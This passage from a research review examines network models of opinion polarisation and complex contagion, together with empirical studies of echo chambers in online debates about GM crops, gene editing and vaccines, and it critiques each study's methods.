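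Suppose sceptics start at 0.7 and supporters at 0.3, with nine in ten contacts in a person's own group and $b = 1$. A sceptic's contacts have an average opinion of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which alone would make the sceptic slightly less worried. Weighting by the sceptic's own opinion gives the case for harm a score of 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.462 and the case for safety a score of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102. The sceptic's new opinion is 0.462/(0.462 + 0.102), or 0.82. The contacts in the sceptic's own group are now more worried too, so the sceptic moves to 0.93 in the next round and 0.99 in the one after. Supporters move towards 0 at the same speed.

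Dandekar and colleagues find three possible outcomes for two equal groups that start equally far from the middle. If $b$ is at least 1, the groups move to opposite extremes. If $b$ is below 1 but at least $2(1-p)$, they settle at a permanent disagreement. If it is lower than that, they reach agreement in the middle. From the same starting opinions, the results are:

| Bias $b$ | Contacts in own group | Sceptics end at | Supporters end at |
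|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that homophily alone is not enough to polarise a society. The table shows that it can matter a lot when people have a moderate bias. At $b = 0.5$, people with 70% of their contacts in their own group end up agreeing, while people with 90% end up near the extremes. Segregation matters less when the bias is strong. If $b$ is above 1, even a person with perfectly balanced sources will drift to the nearer extreme, so adding cross-group ties may not help.

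Disagreement can be permanent without becoming more extreme. At $b = 0.25$, sceptics who start at 0.7 become more worried, but those who start at 0.9 become less worried, because both end at 0.81. The overall average stays at 0.5 throughout because supporters move by the same amount in the opposite direction, so biased assimilation is as much a theory of hype as of technophobia.

Dandekar and colleagues included the bias in their model because experiments had found it. They rely mainly on a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people with opposing views read the same mixed evidence and reported becoming more extreme. They did not estimate $b$ from data, so we can't tell which row of the table fits a debate about vaccines. The chain model of risk messages contains a related bias, but it affects what people pass on rather than what they accept.

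Opinions may become more extreme even without this bias if an algorithm favours whatever a person already likes. Dandekar and colleagues analysed simple recommendation algorithms for a shop selling red and blue books. One recommends the book that scores highest for a given customer. A customer whose collection is 60% red gets a red recommendation, so the collection becomes redder even if the customer would happily buy either colour. Two others pick one of the customer's books at random and then look for something similar. These make collections more one-sided only if the customer is biased.

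### When opposing views repel or go unheard

Other theorists assume that opposing views push people away. Starnini and colleagues describe several such models, in which opinions can move beyond the most extreme position anyone held at the start. Under this assumption, segregation has the opposite effect and slows polarisation, while new cross-group ties speed it up. Suppose members of two equal groups move away from each opposing message by a tenth of the distance to it. The gap between the groups grows by 10% a round if they mix freely, by 2% if nine in ten messages come from a person's own group, and by 0.2% if 99 in 100 do.

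In bounded confidence models, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. In one version that Starnini and colleagues review, when two people meet, their opinions move closer only if they differ by less than a fixed limit. When opinions start out evenly spread from 0 to 1, a limit above 0.5 leads to complete agreement, while lower limits can leave separate clusters. But if everyone starts at either 0.8 or 0.2, neither group moves under a limit of 0.5, however many ties connect them. Only people with intermediate views could bring the groups together. In some simulations, slower opinion change leads to wider agreement because these people keep their middle position for longer.

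### When one source isn't enough

The models so far describe opinions that shift gradually. A second family describes whether people adopt a story at all. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagion, where one source is enough, from complex contagion, where a person needs two or more. Only different sources count, so hearing a story five times from the same friend counts as one.

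People will repeat a football score or some rumours after hearing them once, but they wait for confirmation when a story is surprising enough. Centola and Macy suggest several reasons for waiting. A story that several people tell is less likely to be one person's invention. Joining a protest or refusing a treatment also feels more legitimate, and may be less risky, when friends have already done it.

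A small example shows how this changes the effect of cross-group ties. Sixteen people stand in a ring, each tied to the two nearest people on each side, and each believes a story after hearing it from two believers. At the start, only persons 1 and 2 believe it. Person 3 is tied to both of them, so believes it next. Person 4 then hears it from 2 and 3, and the story spreads in this way until everyone in the ring believes it.

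If one source were enough, a single tie from person 2 to person 10, on the far side, would carry the story across at once. When two are needed, person 10 has heard it only from person 2 and does nothing. A second tie, from person 1 to person 10, convinces person 10, but nobody else nearby has more than one believing contact, so the story stops there. A third tie, from person 2 to person 11, gives person 11 two sources, and the story can then spread from the far side too. The story therefore needs three ties to cross, while a simple contagion needs one. Centola and Macy show that on such a ring a story that needs $a$ sources requires $a(a+1)/2$ ties, so one that needs four sources requires ten ties.

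A few scattered links between sceptics and everyone else might therefore spread the news that the sceptics are worried without making others worry. Friendships inside a group are redundant for spreading news, but they provide the repeated confirmation people need before they accept a doubtful story. This affects how far the story spreads, but nothing in the model makes it more negative.

This conclusion depends on people keeping strictly to their thresholds. *Complex Contagions* argues that long ties hold such stories back, but *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that they speed the spread if people occasionally adopt with fewer sources than they normally need. In the ring, person 10 would sometimes believe the story after hearing it only from person 2, and then start a second outbreak. Thresholds also differ between people. *Emergent Directedness in Social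 Contagion* (2025) argues that the routes open to a complex contagion depend on who has which threshold as well as on who knows whom, so a map of a network's ties would not be enough to predict where a story will go.

Thresholds may also depend on who is speaking. *Echo chambers and information transmission biases in homophilic and heterophilic networks* (2022) reports that homophily barely affects simple contagion but strongly affects complex contagion. But a model in which everybody had the same threshold did not produce the strong echo chambers seen in real networks. The paper therefore proposes a hybrid model in which people accept a story from a sympathetic source on first hearing but need several exposures when they distrust the source. This seems to describe vaccine disputes more naturally, since a person may believe a friend at once but demand much more from a health ministry.

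### The right amount of segregation for a story

If close-knit groups help a story take hold and ties between groups help it spread beyond them, there should be a level of segregation at which it spreads furthest. *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* (Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) tests this in simulated networks of about 131,000 people, split into two equal communities, with an average of 20 ties per person. A person adopts the story once more than 40% of their contacts have adopted it. The early adopters are all in one community and make up 34% of its members, or 17% of the whole population.

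| Cross-group share of ties | Early adopters among an average member's contacts in the first community | Contacts in the first community for an average member of the second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 10% | Story fills the first community and stays there |
| 22% | 27% | 22% | Story reaches nearly everyone |
| 50% | 17% | 50% | Story stalls where it began |

None of the starting figures in the second column reaches 40%, but the share varies by chance from person to person. When the average is 31%, quite a few people have more than 40% early adopters among their contacts. They adopt the story, which raises the share for their friends, and it soon spreads through the first community. When ties are random, the early adopters are spread too thinly among people's contacts for this to start. The story crosses to the second community in the same way. If 22% of its members' ties lead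 to the first community, a few members have enough adopters among their contacts to start the process again, but almost none do if the figure is 10%.

A story needs the fewest early adopters to reach everyone when about 22% of ties cross between groups. This corresponds to a Coleman index of about 0.57, well below the 0.80 in the earlier example. In this model, if groups were as closed as in that example, the story would not spread beyond the one where it started.

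Nematzadeh and colleagues found that the best value rises when people have more ties. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2019) found that speed also has a best level of segregation, which varies with the number of early adopters and with how many people the story is supposed to reach. The story needs many early adopters to spread. When they were only 10% of the population, or a fifth of their own community, it barely spread at any level of segregation. This requirement is a poor fit for a rumour that begins with one post, though it may fit a new accusation against a company that a third of a group already distrusts.

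### Echo chambers as starting points

Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, simulated networks of 100 people with eight contacts each on average. In each network, 20 people formed a possible echo chamber. The story began with one member of this group and all of that member's contacts, roughly as a single post would. Törnberg replaced a share of the group's outside ties with ties between its members and counted how often the story reached more than half of the network.

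With a threshold of 27% of a person's contacts, the story succeeded in about 65% of runs when the network was random. It succeeded in more than 85% when 60% of the group's outside ties had moved inside. Above 70%, the success rate fell quickly because too few ties still linked the group to everyone else. Successful stories spread through the group first and then through the rest of the network.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Replacing an outside tie with an inside one gives the group's members more contacts, since both ends of the new tie are in the group. At the peak, members average about 12 contacts each, up from eight. Every run begins with one member and all of that member's contacts believing the story, so more segregated networks also start with more believers. This may explain some of the rise from 65% to 85%.

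Törnberg also lowered the threshold inside the group, to represent people who are more ready to believe this particular story. A lower threshold makes any story spread further, so Törnberg compared these networks with ones in which the same number of easily persuaded people were scattered at random. Segregation increased the story's spread more when those people were together in the closed group. The more easily persuaded they were, the more outside ties the group could have and still help the story spread, because the story needed less reinforcement inside the group to take hold there.

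Törnberg also ran the model on networks built from politicians' retweets, with a political party as the possible echo chamber. This time the retweets determined how closed each party was. Stories again succeeded most often when they started in a moderately closed group, with a peak at 0.55 to 0.6, compared with the earlier peak of 0.6. In these networks, though, starting the story in an echo chamber made almost no difference unless its members were also easier to persuade. Real networks contain many clusters, so a story that starts with a random person usually starts in a cluster anyway. These runs show that the mechanism can work in networks with a realistic shape, but the people and their thresholds were still simulated, so the runs are not evidence that any real story spread this way.

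The model does not depend on the story being false, despite the paper's title. A true warning about a medicine, or an exaggerated promise about it, would spread from a closed group in the same way. If the model is right, the group's effect on outsiders matters at least as much as its effect on members. People who have never joined an echo chamber may hear a story because it first spread inside one.

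### When nobody in the group tries the technology

Averaging and contagion models treat a story as something people hear. With a new technology, people can also learn by watching what happens to those who use it. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) studies people who choose between a safe option and a risky one and see how the risky one turned out for their contacts. If few people in a group take the risk, and its members mostly watch each other, they get little information about the risky option and can herd on the safe one, even if their fear is unfounded.

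In the same model, homophily can also help people learn. When people have many contacts and enough members of their own group try the risky option, they learn more from watching their own group than they would from watching the other group. Whether a closed group of farmers learns the truth about a GM seed could depend on whether a few of them plant it.

In models of repeated averaging, homophily changes only how long a population takes to agree. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) uses a model in which people act one after another, where homophily can affect whether the population learns the truth and whether it ever agrees. The sequential model fits a technology that people adopt once, such as a vaccine, better than one they discuss for years.

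### How to tell the models apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but each depends on a different assumption about people, and the assumptions have consequences that researchers could observe:

| Model | Assumption | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | People give opposing views a fair hearing | Groups steadily converge, and faster when they have more cross-group ties |
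| Biased assimilation | People discount evidence against their view | The same balanced report moves sceptics and supporters in opposite directions |
| Repulsion | Opposing views push people away | New cross-group ties make people more extreme |
| Bounded confidence | People ignore distant views | Moderates from the other side change minds and hardliners don't |
| Complex contagion | People wait for several sources | Hearing a story once from each of two friends persuades more than hearing it twice from one |
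| Learning by trying | People learn from their contacts' results | Fear fades after someone in the group uses the technology safely |

The most useful test is to give people new contacts on the other side. They should become more moderate if averaging is right, become more extreme if repulsion is right, and stay where they are if bounded confidence is right. Strongly biased people should become more extreme with or without the new contacts. Comparing people who already have such contacts with people who don't gives much weaker evidence, because those who have them may have been more moderate or more argumentative to begin with.

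Testing for complex contagion is harder outside an experiment. Someone whose five friends all share a story about vaccines probably resembles those friends, and might have believed it after hearing it from only one of them. Researchers also can't infer much about opinions from how far a story spreads. If a warning about gene editing stays inside one group, its members may be growing more frightened with each repetition or slowly losing interest, and repost counts could look the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to ask the same people for their opinions several times and record whom they heard from in between.

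## How segregated are debates about GM crops, gene editing and vaccines?

Debates about GM crops, gene editing and vaccines usually look segregated when researchers map who reposts or likes whose messages, but much more mixed when they map who mentions or replies to whom. This difference explains much of the disagreement over whether these debates contain echo chambers. It also means researchers need to know whether the messages between camps are friendly.

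### GM crops on Weibo

The most detailed evidence on GM crops comes from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Cheng and Jin (2025), in *Echo Chambers and Homophily in the Diffusion of Risk Information*, collected 388,722 reposts of 2,444 posts about the risks of GM organisms. To find out where users stood, four graduate students labelled 16,000 posts as supporting, opposing or neutral. A program that learned from these labels then classified 760,706 posts, with an accuracy of 81% on a test set. Each user's score is

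$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{pro}} + N_{\text{neutral}}}{N_{\text{pro}} + 2N_{\text{neutral}} + N_{\text{against}}}$$

where each $N$ is the number of posts of that kind. Complete opponents score 0 and complete supporters 1. Someone with two supporting posts, two neutral ones and six opposing ones scores 4/12, or 0.33. Cheng and Jin counted everyone below 0.4 as an opponent and combined neutral users with supporters as "non-opponents".

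They then fitted an exponential random graph model, which estimates how the features of a possible tie affect the odds that it exists:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{tie})}{1-P(\text{tie})} = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each $x$ is a feature, such as the gap between two users' scores or the number of triangles the tie would complete, and each $\theta$ is the weight on that feature. Software simulates many networks and adjusts the weights until the simulated networks resemble the real one. Two opponents of GM crops may repost each other because they agree, because one is returning a favour, or because they share a contact. Researchers use the model to try to separate agreement from the other causes.

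In the whole network, the weight on the gap between scores was −2.07. The odds of a tie between two users at opposite ends of the scale were therefore $e^{-2.07}$, or about 13%, of the odds for two users with the same score. When Cheng and Jin analysed the camps separately, the weight was −2.63 among opponents and −1.03 among non-opponents. They conclude that homophily is stronger among opponents.

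Each of these two figures comes from ties within one camp, so neither measures how much opponents avoid supporters. The −2.63 means that strong opponents prefer to repost other strong opponents over mild ones. The largest possible gap in scores between two opponents is 0.4, which lowers the odds of a tie by 65%. Between two non-opponents it is 0.6, which lowers the odds by 46%. The camps still differ, but by less than the weights suggest.

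About 20% of ties joined an opponent to a non-opponent. Cheng and Jin report that such ties were 1.78 times as likely as in a random network, and they argue that Weibo still works partly as a public forum. This is compatible with strong homophily because the model that produced the 1.78 compares pairs with the same gap between their scores. For example, users at 0.35 and 0.45 are in different camps but hardly disagree, and they are more likely to be tied than two opponents who are also 0.1 apart. For people who disagree strongly, the gap matters more than the difference in camp. If the gap's weight is still about −2.07 in this model, the odds of a tie between an opponent at 0.1 and a supporter at 0.9 are 1.78 × 0.19, or about a third, of the odds for two users with the same score.

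Ties between the camps were about half as common as they would be if users mixed at random. The median score was 0.25 and the upper quartile 0.50, so between half and three-quarters of users were opponents, and random mixing would make 38% to 50% of ties cross between the camps. The gap corresponds to a Coleman index of roughly 0.5, where 1 means complete segregation. This estimate is crude because a few accounts had thousands of ties and most had only one. In simulations by Nematzadeh and colleagues, a story could reach everyone from the fewest early adopters when the index was about 0.57. This debate may therefore be open enough for a negative story to spread beyond the camp where it began, though nobody has measured how many sources Weibo users need before they believe a story.

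Cheng and Jin's sampling could have affected the result in either direction. They dropped posts with fewer than 50 reposts, which left about 2% of the original posts on the subject. Posts that popular may be the ones that reached both camps. But Cheng and Jin could only score users who had posted about GM organisms at least five times within a few days of reposting. This excluded more than half of the users and kept the most committed, who are probably more one-sided. About a third of the reposts were also missing because of deletions, privacy settings and limits on what the platform showed.

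A repost isn't always an endorsement, either. Weibo users can add a comment when they repost, and a supporter of GM crops who reposts a scare story to mock it creates a tie between the camps. The 20% therefore includes an unknown number of hostile reposts.

An earlier Weibo study, *Viral misinformation and echo chambers* (Wang and Song, 2020), found more signs of dialogue. In 21,837 posts related to rumours about GM organisms, it found some homophily but also considerable interaction between supporters and opponents, most of which involved giving or asking for information. It may have found more contact than a study of reposts would because it looked at comments. Wang and Song suggest that such exchanges could make polarisation less likely. That depends on their tone, since people can supply a link to humiliate someone, and on whether anybody changes their mind.

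To explain why opponents of GM crops are more closed than other users, Cheng and Jin suggest that opponents rely more on values and overestimate their own knowledge, while supporters weigh the evidence more carefully. They didn't measure any of this on Weibo. People who reject a scientific consensus aren't always the more closed group. In research on climate change that Cheng and Jin cite, sceptics interact more across camps than people who accept the consensus.

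### Scientists and campaigners on gene editing

In the gene-editing debate, the larger closed group seems to consist of supporters. Crossland-Marr, Giurca and colleagues (2023), in *Siloed discourses*, studied a year of English-language tweets from 2021 about the gene-editing method CRISPR in food and agriculture. They concentrated on the 50 most retweeted, of which 18 belonged to scientists, the largest group, and only six to campaign groups.

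The scientists formed a well-connected cluster with universities and journals. They shared each other's papers and described CRISPR as a precise tool that would help with hunger and climate change. A smaller cluster of campaign groups and the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament disputed both claims and circulated a report arguing that precise editing isn't necessarily safe, and that hunger has more to do with poverty and conflict than with crop yields. None of the scientists' leading tweets addressed either argument.

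The critics did not approach the scientists much either. Scientists tagged collaborators and journals in their tweets. Campaigners rarely tagged anyone and used hashtags such as #GMO, which linked CRISPR to the older dispute. Each side was mainly talking to its own audience. Many of the scientists were just announcing new papers to colleagues, which may explain their behaviour. But a sceptical group that shared only its own members' work and ignored every objection would look like an echo chamber, and the same standard should apply to the scientists.

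The search may have missed some of the argument. Crossland-Marr and colleagues kept only tweets that mentioned CRISPR along with words about farming and gene editing, so they would have excluded a scientist's reply such as "that isn't what the study found". They also examined only the most retweeted tweets closely. They saw little open argument in their wider collection either, but they had filtered it with the same words.

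### Vaccines on Facebook and Twitter

One large study of the vaccine debate used Facebook. Schmidt, Zollo and colleagues (2018), in *Polarization of the Vaccination Debate on Facebook*, followed 2.6 million users who liked or commented on posts from 145 pro-vaccine and 98 anti-vaccine pages between 2010 and 2017. For each user with at least ten likes, they calculated

$$\rho = \frac{x - y}{x + y}$$

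where $x$ is the number of likes on one side's pages and $y$ the number on the other's. A user who likes both sides equally scores 0. Most users scored 1 or −1, which means that all their likes went to one side.

Some of this one-sidedness would appear even if nobody avoided the other side. Pro-vaccine users interacted with an average of only 1.42 pages, and anti-vaccine users with 2.45. Anyone who likes posts on a single page must score 1 or −1, and two pages picked at random from the 243 would have a 52% chance of being on the same side. Schmidt and colleagues give no baseline that accounts for this.

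Likes also show what people approve of, not what they see. A vaccine sceptic who reads pro-vaccine posts every day without liking any looks the same in these data as one who never comes across them. The results therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that accurate campaigns are likely to reach only people who already favour vaccines. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that such campaigns could backfire, but they did not test this.

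*Falling into the Echo Chamber* (Cossard, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2020) studied Twitter in Italy during an argument over compulsory vaccination for schoolchildren. Software split the retweet network into 11,334 vaccine advocates and 6,065 sceptics. About 5% of users fitted neither side, and they were discussing vaccines for cats and dogs. The split was meaningful, since human readers who judged a sample of 100 users agreed with it in about 96% of cases. This check matters because software can find two halves in almost any network, as Salloum and colleagues showed.

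Cossard and colleagues then measured how separate the two sides were, with a score based on random walks along the ties. Zero means an average user is equally likely to meet information from either side, and 1 means complete separation. The score was 0.80 for retweets, 0.70 for follows and 0.34 for mentions. The retweet score is high partly because the researchers used retweets to define the sides. The follow score is better evidence of an echo chamber, because people get much of what they read from the accounts they follow. But the researchers did not subtract the score of shuffled networks, so all three figures are probably too high.

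Vaccine sceptics often mentioned advocates, usually to attack them, while advocates mostly ignored the sceptics. A random walk that followed mentions reached the advocates with a probability of 0.46 when it started among the sceptics, compared with 0.18 in the other direction. The groups also differed politically. Words about immigration and Europe were among the best predictors that a user would join the sceptics, so some of the separation over vaccines may be a by-product of people following others who share their politics.

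### COVID-19 and mRNA vaccines

Italy's debate about Covid-19 vaccines looked even more divided. *Dynamics of toxic behavior in the Covid-19 vaccination debate* (Bouleimen, Pagan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 9,278 very active Twitter users from December 2020 to October 2021. The two main camps were almost equal in size, so random mixing would have sent about half of each camp's interactions to the other. The actual shares were about 3% for the pro-vaccine camp and 5% for the anti-vaccine camp. These figures combine retweets, quotes and replies. Retweets made up about half of all the tweets collected, so the rate of contact in replies alone was probably higher.

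In both camps, the users who interacted with the other side were often the rudest. Bouleimen and colleagues used software to rate how toxic each tweet was, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive others away. Before May 2021, the most toxic quarter of pro-vaccine users interacted with the other camp at 6.5 times the rate of other pro-vaccine users. Afterwards, the ratio rose to about 13. Among anti-vaccine users, it fell from 2.8 to about 2.

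In *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire*, Seki, Murata and colleagues (2026) collected Japanese posts from 2024 about "shedding", the belief that people who have received mRNA vaccines give off substances that harm those around them. There is no scientific evidence for this. The claim drew attention that October, when Japan began routine COVID-19 vaccinations with vaccines that included a new type whose mRNA copies itself inside cells.

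Seki and colleagues mapped posts instead of people. They linked two posts when at least 30% of the users who reposted the less-reposted one had also reposted the other. Software found 16 clusters, and the researchers merged those with the most reposters in common. Two clusters, one promoting the claim and one denying it, then held 96.6% of the posts. Merging made a simple split more likely, but the separation was real. The published counts imply that only about 400 of the roughly 26,000 people who reposted such posts in the 40 days before October reposted both sides.

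The cluster that promoted the "shedding" claim was five times as large as the other. This is weak evidence about Japanese opinion, because "shedding" is a sceptics' term and a search for it mostly finds sceptics. Seki and colleagues also warn that some reposts may be hostile. They thank Meiji Seika Pharma, which sells the new vaccine in Japan, for its cooperation, and state that the company had no role in the analysis.

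*Analyzing information sharing behaviors during stance formation on COVID-19 vaccination* covers Japanese Twitter users, including those with no firm view, whom many studies leave out. Supporters and opponents of vaccination had few retweet ties with each other, but both had more ties to neutral users. Leaving out neutral users would hide this indirect connection between the two sides. It could also make agreement look less likely than it is, because in bounded confidence models only people with intermediate views can bring distant groups together.

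The strongest evidence against separate camps comes from English-language tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. *Topics in Antivax and Provax Discourse* covers 8.6 million users, and 61.8% of those who posted an anti-vaccine tweet also posted a pro-vaccine one. The paper describes the like-minded clusters in the retweet network as "far from isolated". However, software labelled the tweets, and one mislabelled tweet is enough to put someone on both sides. If the software mislabels one tweet in 20, a firm supporter who posts ten tweets has a 40% chance of appearing to switch sides at least once. Pro-vaccine tweets outnumbered anti-vaccine ones by more than three to one, so even a low error rate could produce many false switchers. Some of the mixing is probably real, since the sample included casual users as well as the committed ones that Bouleimen and colleagues selected.

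*To be a pro-vax or not, the COVID-19 vaccine conundrum on Twitter* (2023) examines users who posted on both sides. Their reply threads mostly connected people from opposite camps, which the paper presents as a sign that echo chambers have "leaky walls". But people who post on both sides are the least likely to be isolated, so their replies can't show how closed the debate was for everyone else.

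### Reposts, replies and signed networks

The effect of choosing one type of tie over another is clearest in a dispute unrelated to technology. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) studied Dutch tweets about Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, a winter festival character whom white people traditionally play in blackface. Only 3.5% of retweet ties joined a supporter of the character to an opponent, compared with 64.5% of mention ties. On the E-I index, retweets score −0.93, close to complete separation, and mentions score +0.29.

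Both figures describe the same debate. People can retweet a message they agree with, but they need to mention someone to argue with them. If a researcher combines the two types of tie, the result depends on how common each one is. If 80 of every 100 ties were retweets and 20 were mentions, about 16 would cross between the sides. The debate could therefore look closed, open or somewhere in between, depending on which ties the researcher counts.

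The same pattern appears in the vaccine debate:

| Study | Measure | Retweets or likes | Mentions or comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuchenius and colleagues, Zwarte Piet | Share of ties between sides | 3.5% | 64.5% |
| Cossard and colleagues, vaccines on Twitter | Separation score, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Schmidt and colleagues, vaccines on Facebook | Match between pages' shared users and the two camps (0.50 by chance) | 0.77 | 0.59 |

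Keuchenius and colleagues then built a signed network, in which each tie is friendly or hostile. Suppose Anna and Ben support each other and both insult Carla. A network without signs has ties between all three, so Carla looks like a member of their group, whereas a signed network shows her on the opposing side. Software for finding communities can use the signs to put friendly ties inside groups and hostile ones between them. In the Dutch mention network without signs, the software put 99.6% of users in a single community. In the signed network, it found two communities, which closely matched the two sides of the dispute.

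To classify ties as friendly or hostile, four people read about 6,000 mentions and judged whether each expressed agreement, disagreement or neither. A program trained on their labels classified the rest, and the researchers counted every retweet as friendly. They found that 81.6% of the ties between the sides were hostile, while 96.6% of those within a side were friendly. A small number of very active users produced much of the hostility. A third of Zwarte Piet's supporters had a hostile tie to at least one other user, compared with 18% of opponents.

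The 81.6% may be too high. The human readers often disagreed about whether a mention was friendly or hostile, with an agreement score of only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The program was also given both users' predicted opinions. If it learned that people on opposite sides usually attack each other, it could have marked an ambiguous mention as hostile because the two users were on opposite sides. The high share of friendly ties within each side also depends on counting every retweet as friendly. Still, these errors are unlikely to have made a mostly friendly exchange look four-fifths hostile.

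It isn't clear how far the Dutch result applies to technology, since a dispute about racism and national tradition could easily be angrier than one about crops. Cossard and colleagues read some of the messages between Italian vaccine camps and found mostly attacks, which fits the Dutch result, but Wang and Song found mostly information in the GM debate, which fits less well. None of these technology studies classified every tie by tone, so there is no figure for vaccines or GM crops to compare with the 81.6%.

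### Do some platforms separate people more than others?

Platforms offer different kinds of tie, so comparisons between them have the same problem. Facebook users like pages, Twitter users follow accounts, and Reddit users join forums called subreddits, where everyone can read the same discussion. Cinelli and colleagues reported in 2021 that Facebook and Twitter users gathered in like-minded clusters, but found only a single cluster of users on Reddit. They also found that news readers were more segregated on Facebook than on Reddit.

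Reddit's reputation for openness may depend on how researchers measure segregation. In *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse*, Cirulli, Desiderio and colleagues (2025) analysed 120.4 million comments in 498 political subreddits from 2013 to 2017. They built one network connecting subreddits that had more users in common than their size and activity would predict, and another connecting subreddits that shared links to the same news sites. They called a group of subreddits an echo chamber if it appeared in both networks. They found such groups among Democratic and conservative subreddits, especially after the 2016 US election.

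This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier work. Cheng and Jin describe a study of the same election in which supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton interacted with each other on Reddit more than chance would predict. Both results could be true if people argued in a few large forums and spent the rest of their time in smaller ones with their own side. The arguments would show up in data on replies, and the smaller forums in data on shared membership.

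Cirulli and colleagues also report that contact between groups increased around the election while the average comment score, which depends on readers' votes, fell. They interpret this as growing antagonism. But they divided each score by the number of active users in the subreddit. If the number of active users grows faster than the number of votes on a typical comment, the average falls even when nobody becomes more hostile.

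Studies of YouTube can also measure ties through replies to comments. *Who Shapes Brazil's Vaccine Debate?* (2026) reports that the probability of a favourable comment about vaccines drawing a favourable reply peaked at 0.69. Even at that peak, almost a third of replies to favourable comments were neutral or opposed, far more than the 3% of interactions that crossed between the camps in the Italian pandemic study. This difference does not show that YouTube is more open than Twitter, because the Italian figure includes retweets. A fair comparison would need the same debate, country, period and kind of tie on both platforms, and none of these studies makes one.

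### Isolation or conflict?

Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, argues that the idea of isolated groups is mistaken. In *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation*, he points out that people with different politics get nearly the same results from search engines, and that most people don't choose their contacts for their politics. Family, work and hobbies bring people with different opinions into the same feed. Committed partisans also have reasons to stay in touch with the other side, because they need to know what their opponents think in order to attack it, and they can't recruit anyone if they only talk to each other.

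Bruns cites a 2011 study by Gentzkow and Shapiro, which found that visitors to the white supremacist site Stormfront were more likely than visitors to Yahoo News to read the *New York Times*. Another of Bruns's examples is the far-right site Breitbart, which often links to the *New York Times* to show its readers what they are supposed to reject. Bruns thinks the real problem is too much connection. People face more information than they can judge, and some respond by avoiding the news or turning to sources that offer simple explanations.

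The evidence supports Bruns's view that sceptics do encounter the other side. The Italian vaccine sceptics clearly knew who the advocates were and what they thought. But Bruns also argues that separation would have to be nearly total to do serious harm, which is a demanding standard. An echo chamber in the ordinary sense only requires that most messages come from the group's own members. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, partial separation was enough to keep moderately biased people from agreeing.

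People who read their opponents in order to reject them also fit Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber, which depends on distrust rather than lack of contact. Much of the dispute between Bruns and believers in echo chambers is therefore about which definition to use. Keuchenius and colleagues keep the term but redefine it around hostility between groups. They suggest that conflict with outsiders and solidarity within the group reinforce each other and drive polarisation. Their data fit this idea, but a single network built from 17 months of tweets can't show which came first.

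Neither side of the dispute has much evidence about people who rarely post. The 9,278 users Bouleimen and colleagues studied were only 1.7% of the users in their data but wrote nearly half of the tweets. Someone who feels uneasy about GM food but never posts about it might hear both sides, one side or almost nothing. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by studying posts and reposts, but they might be able to by surveying people about all the media they use.

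Hostile ties are also a problem for the network models, because in most of them a tie between groups lets opinions spread from one to the other. A jeering reply may contain an argument, but it seems more likely to push people away than to persuade them. If such replies do push people away, a vaccine debate that gained thousands of them would score as less segregated on the E-I index while the two camps' views moved further apart.

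## Do closed communities make people more negative, or do worried people gather in them?

The most active members of closed online communities tend to write the most negative comments. The community may have made them more negative, but the same pattern would appear if angry people were more likely to join, or if they wrote more. To separate influence from selection, researchers need to follow the same people before and after they join, or assign people to groups at random. They have done both, though mostly on topics other than technology.

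### Science and conspiracy pages on Facebook

Zollo, Kralj Novak and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional Dynamics in the Age of Misinformation*, studied 73 public Italian Facebook pages from 2010 to 2014, classing 34 as science pages and 39 as conspiracy pages. Some of each kind dealt with disputed technologies. The science list included pages promoting vaccines and defending animal experiments, and the conspiracy list included an anti-vaccine page and several about "chemtrails", the supposed spraying of chemicals from aircraft. About 280,000 people wrote just over a million comments on the pages.

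To measure the tone of these comments, 22 Italian speakers read about 20,000 of them and judged whether each writer was happy, unhappy or neutral. A program trained on their labels classified the rest. It matched the human label 64% of the time, while two human readers agreed with each other 72% of the time. It confused positive with negative in only 3% of cases. The labels describe the writer's mood, regardless of what it is directed at, so comments from a parent furious about a vaccine and a doctor furious with that parent would both count as negative.

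On conspiracy pages, 49% of comments were negative, compared with 30% on science pages. Part of this gap may come from what the pages post, because a story about a secret plot is more likely to anger readers than a story about a comet.

Zollo and colleagues then looked at committed users, who had given more than 95% of their likes to one type of page. In both communities, people who commented more were more negative on average, and tone declined more steeply with commenting among science users. Longer threads were more negative on both types of page. The researchers shuffled the tone labels among the comments 10,000 times and never found such a steep decline, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

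Another of their results may come from how they averaged the scores. They scored a negative comment as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a positive one as 1, and they counted a person as negative if their comments averaged −0.3 or lower. By this rule, 55% of all commenters on conspiracy pages were negative, but 66% of the committed ones were. But they left anyone who had written only one comment out of the committed group. Suppose everyone on these pages had the same mood and wrote negative comments 49% of the time, neutral ones 41% and positive ones 10%. Then 49% of people with one comment would count as negative, but 64% of people with two would, because a negative and a neutral comment average −0.5. The committed users could therefore look more negative even if commitment had no effect on anyone's mood.

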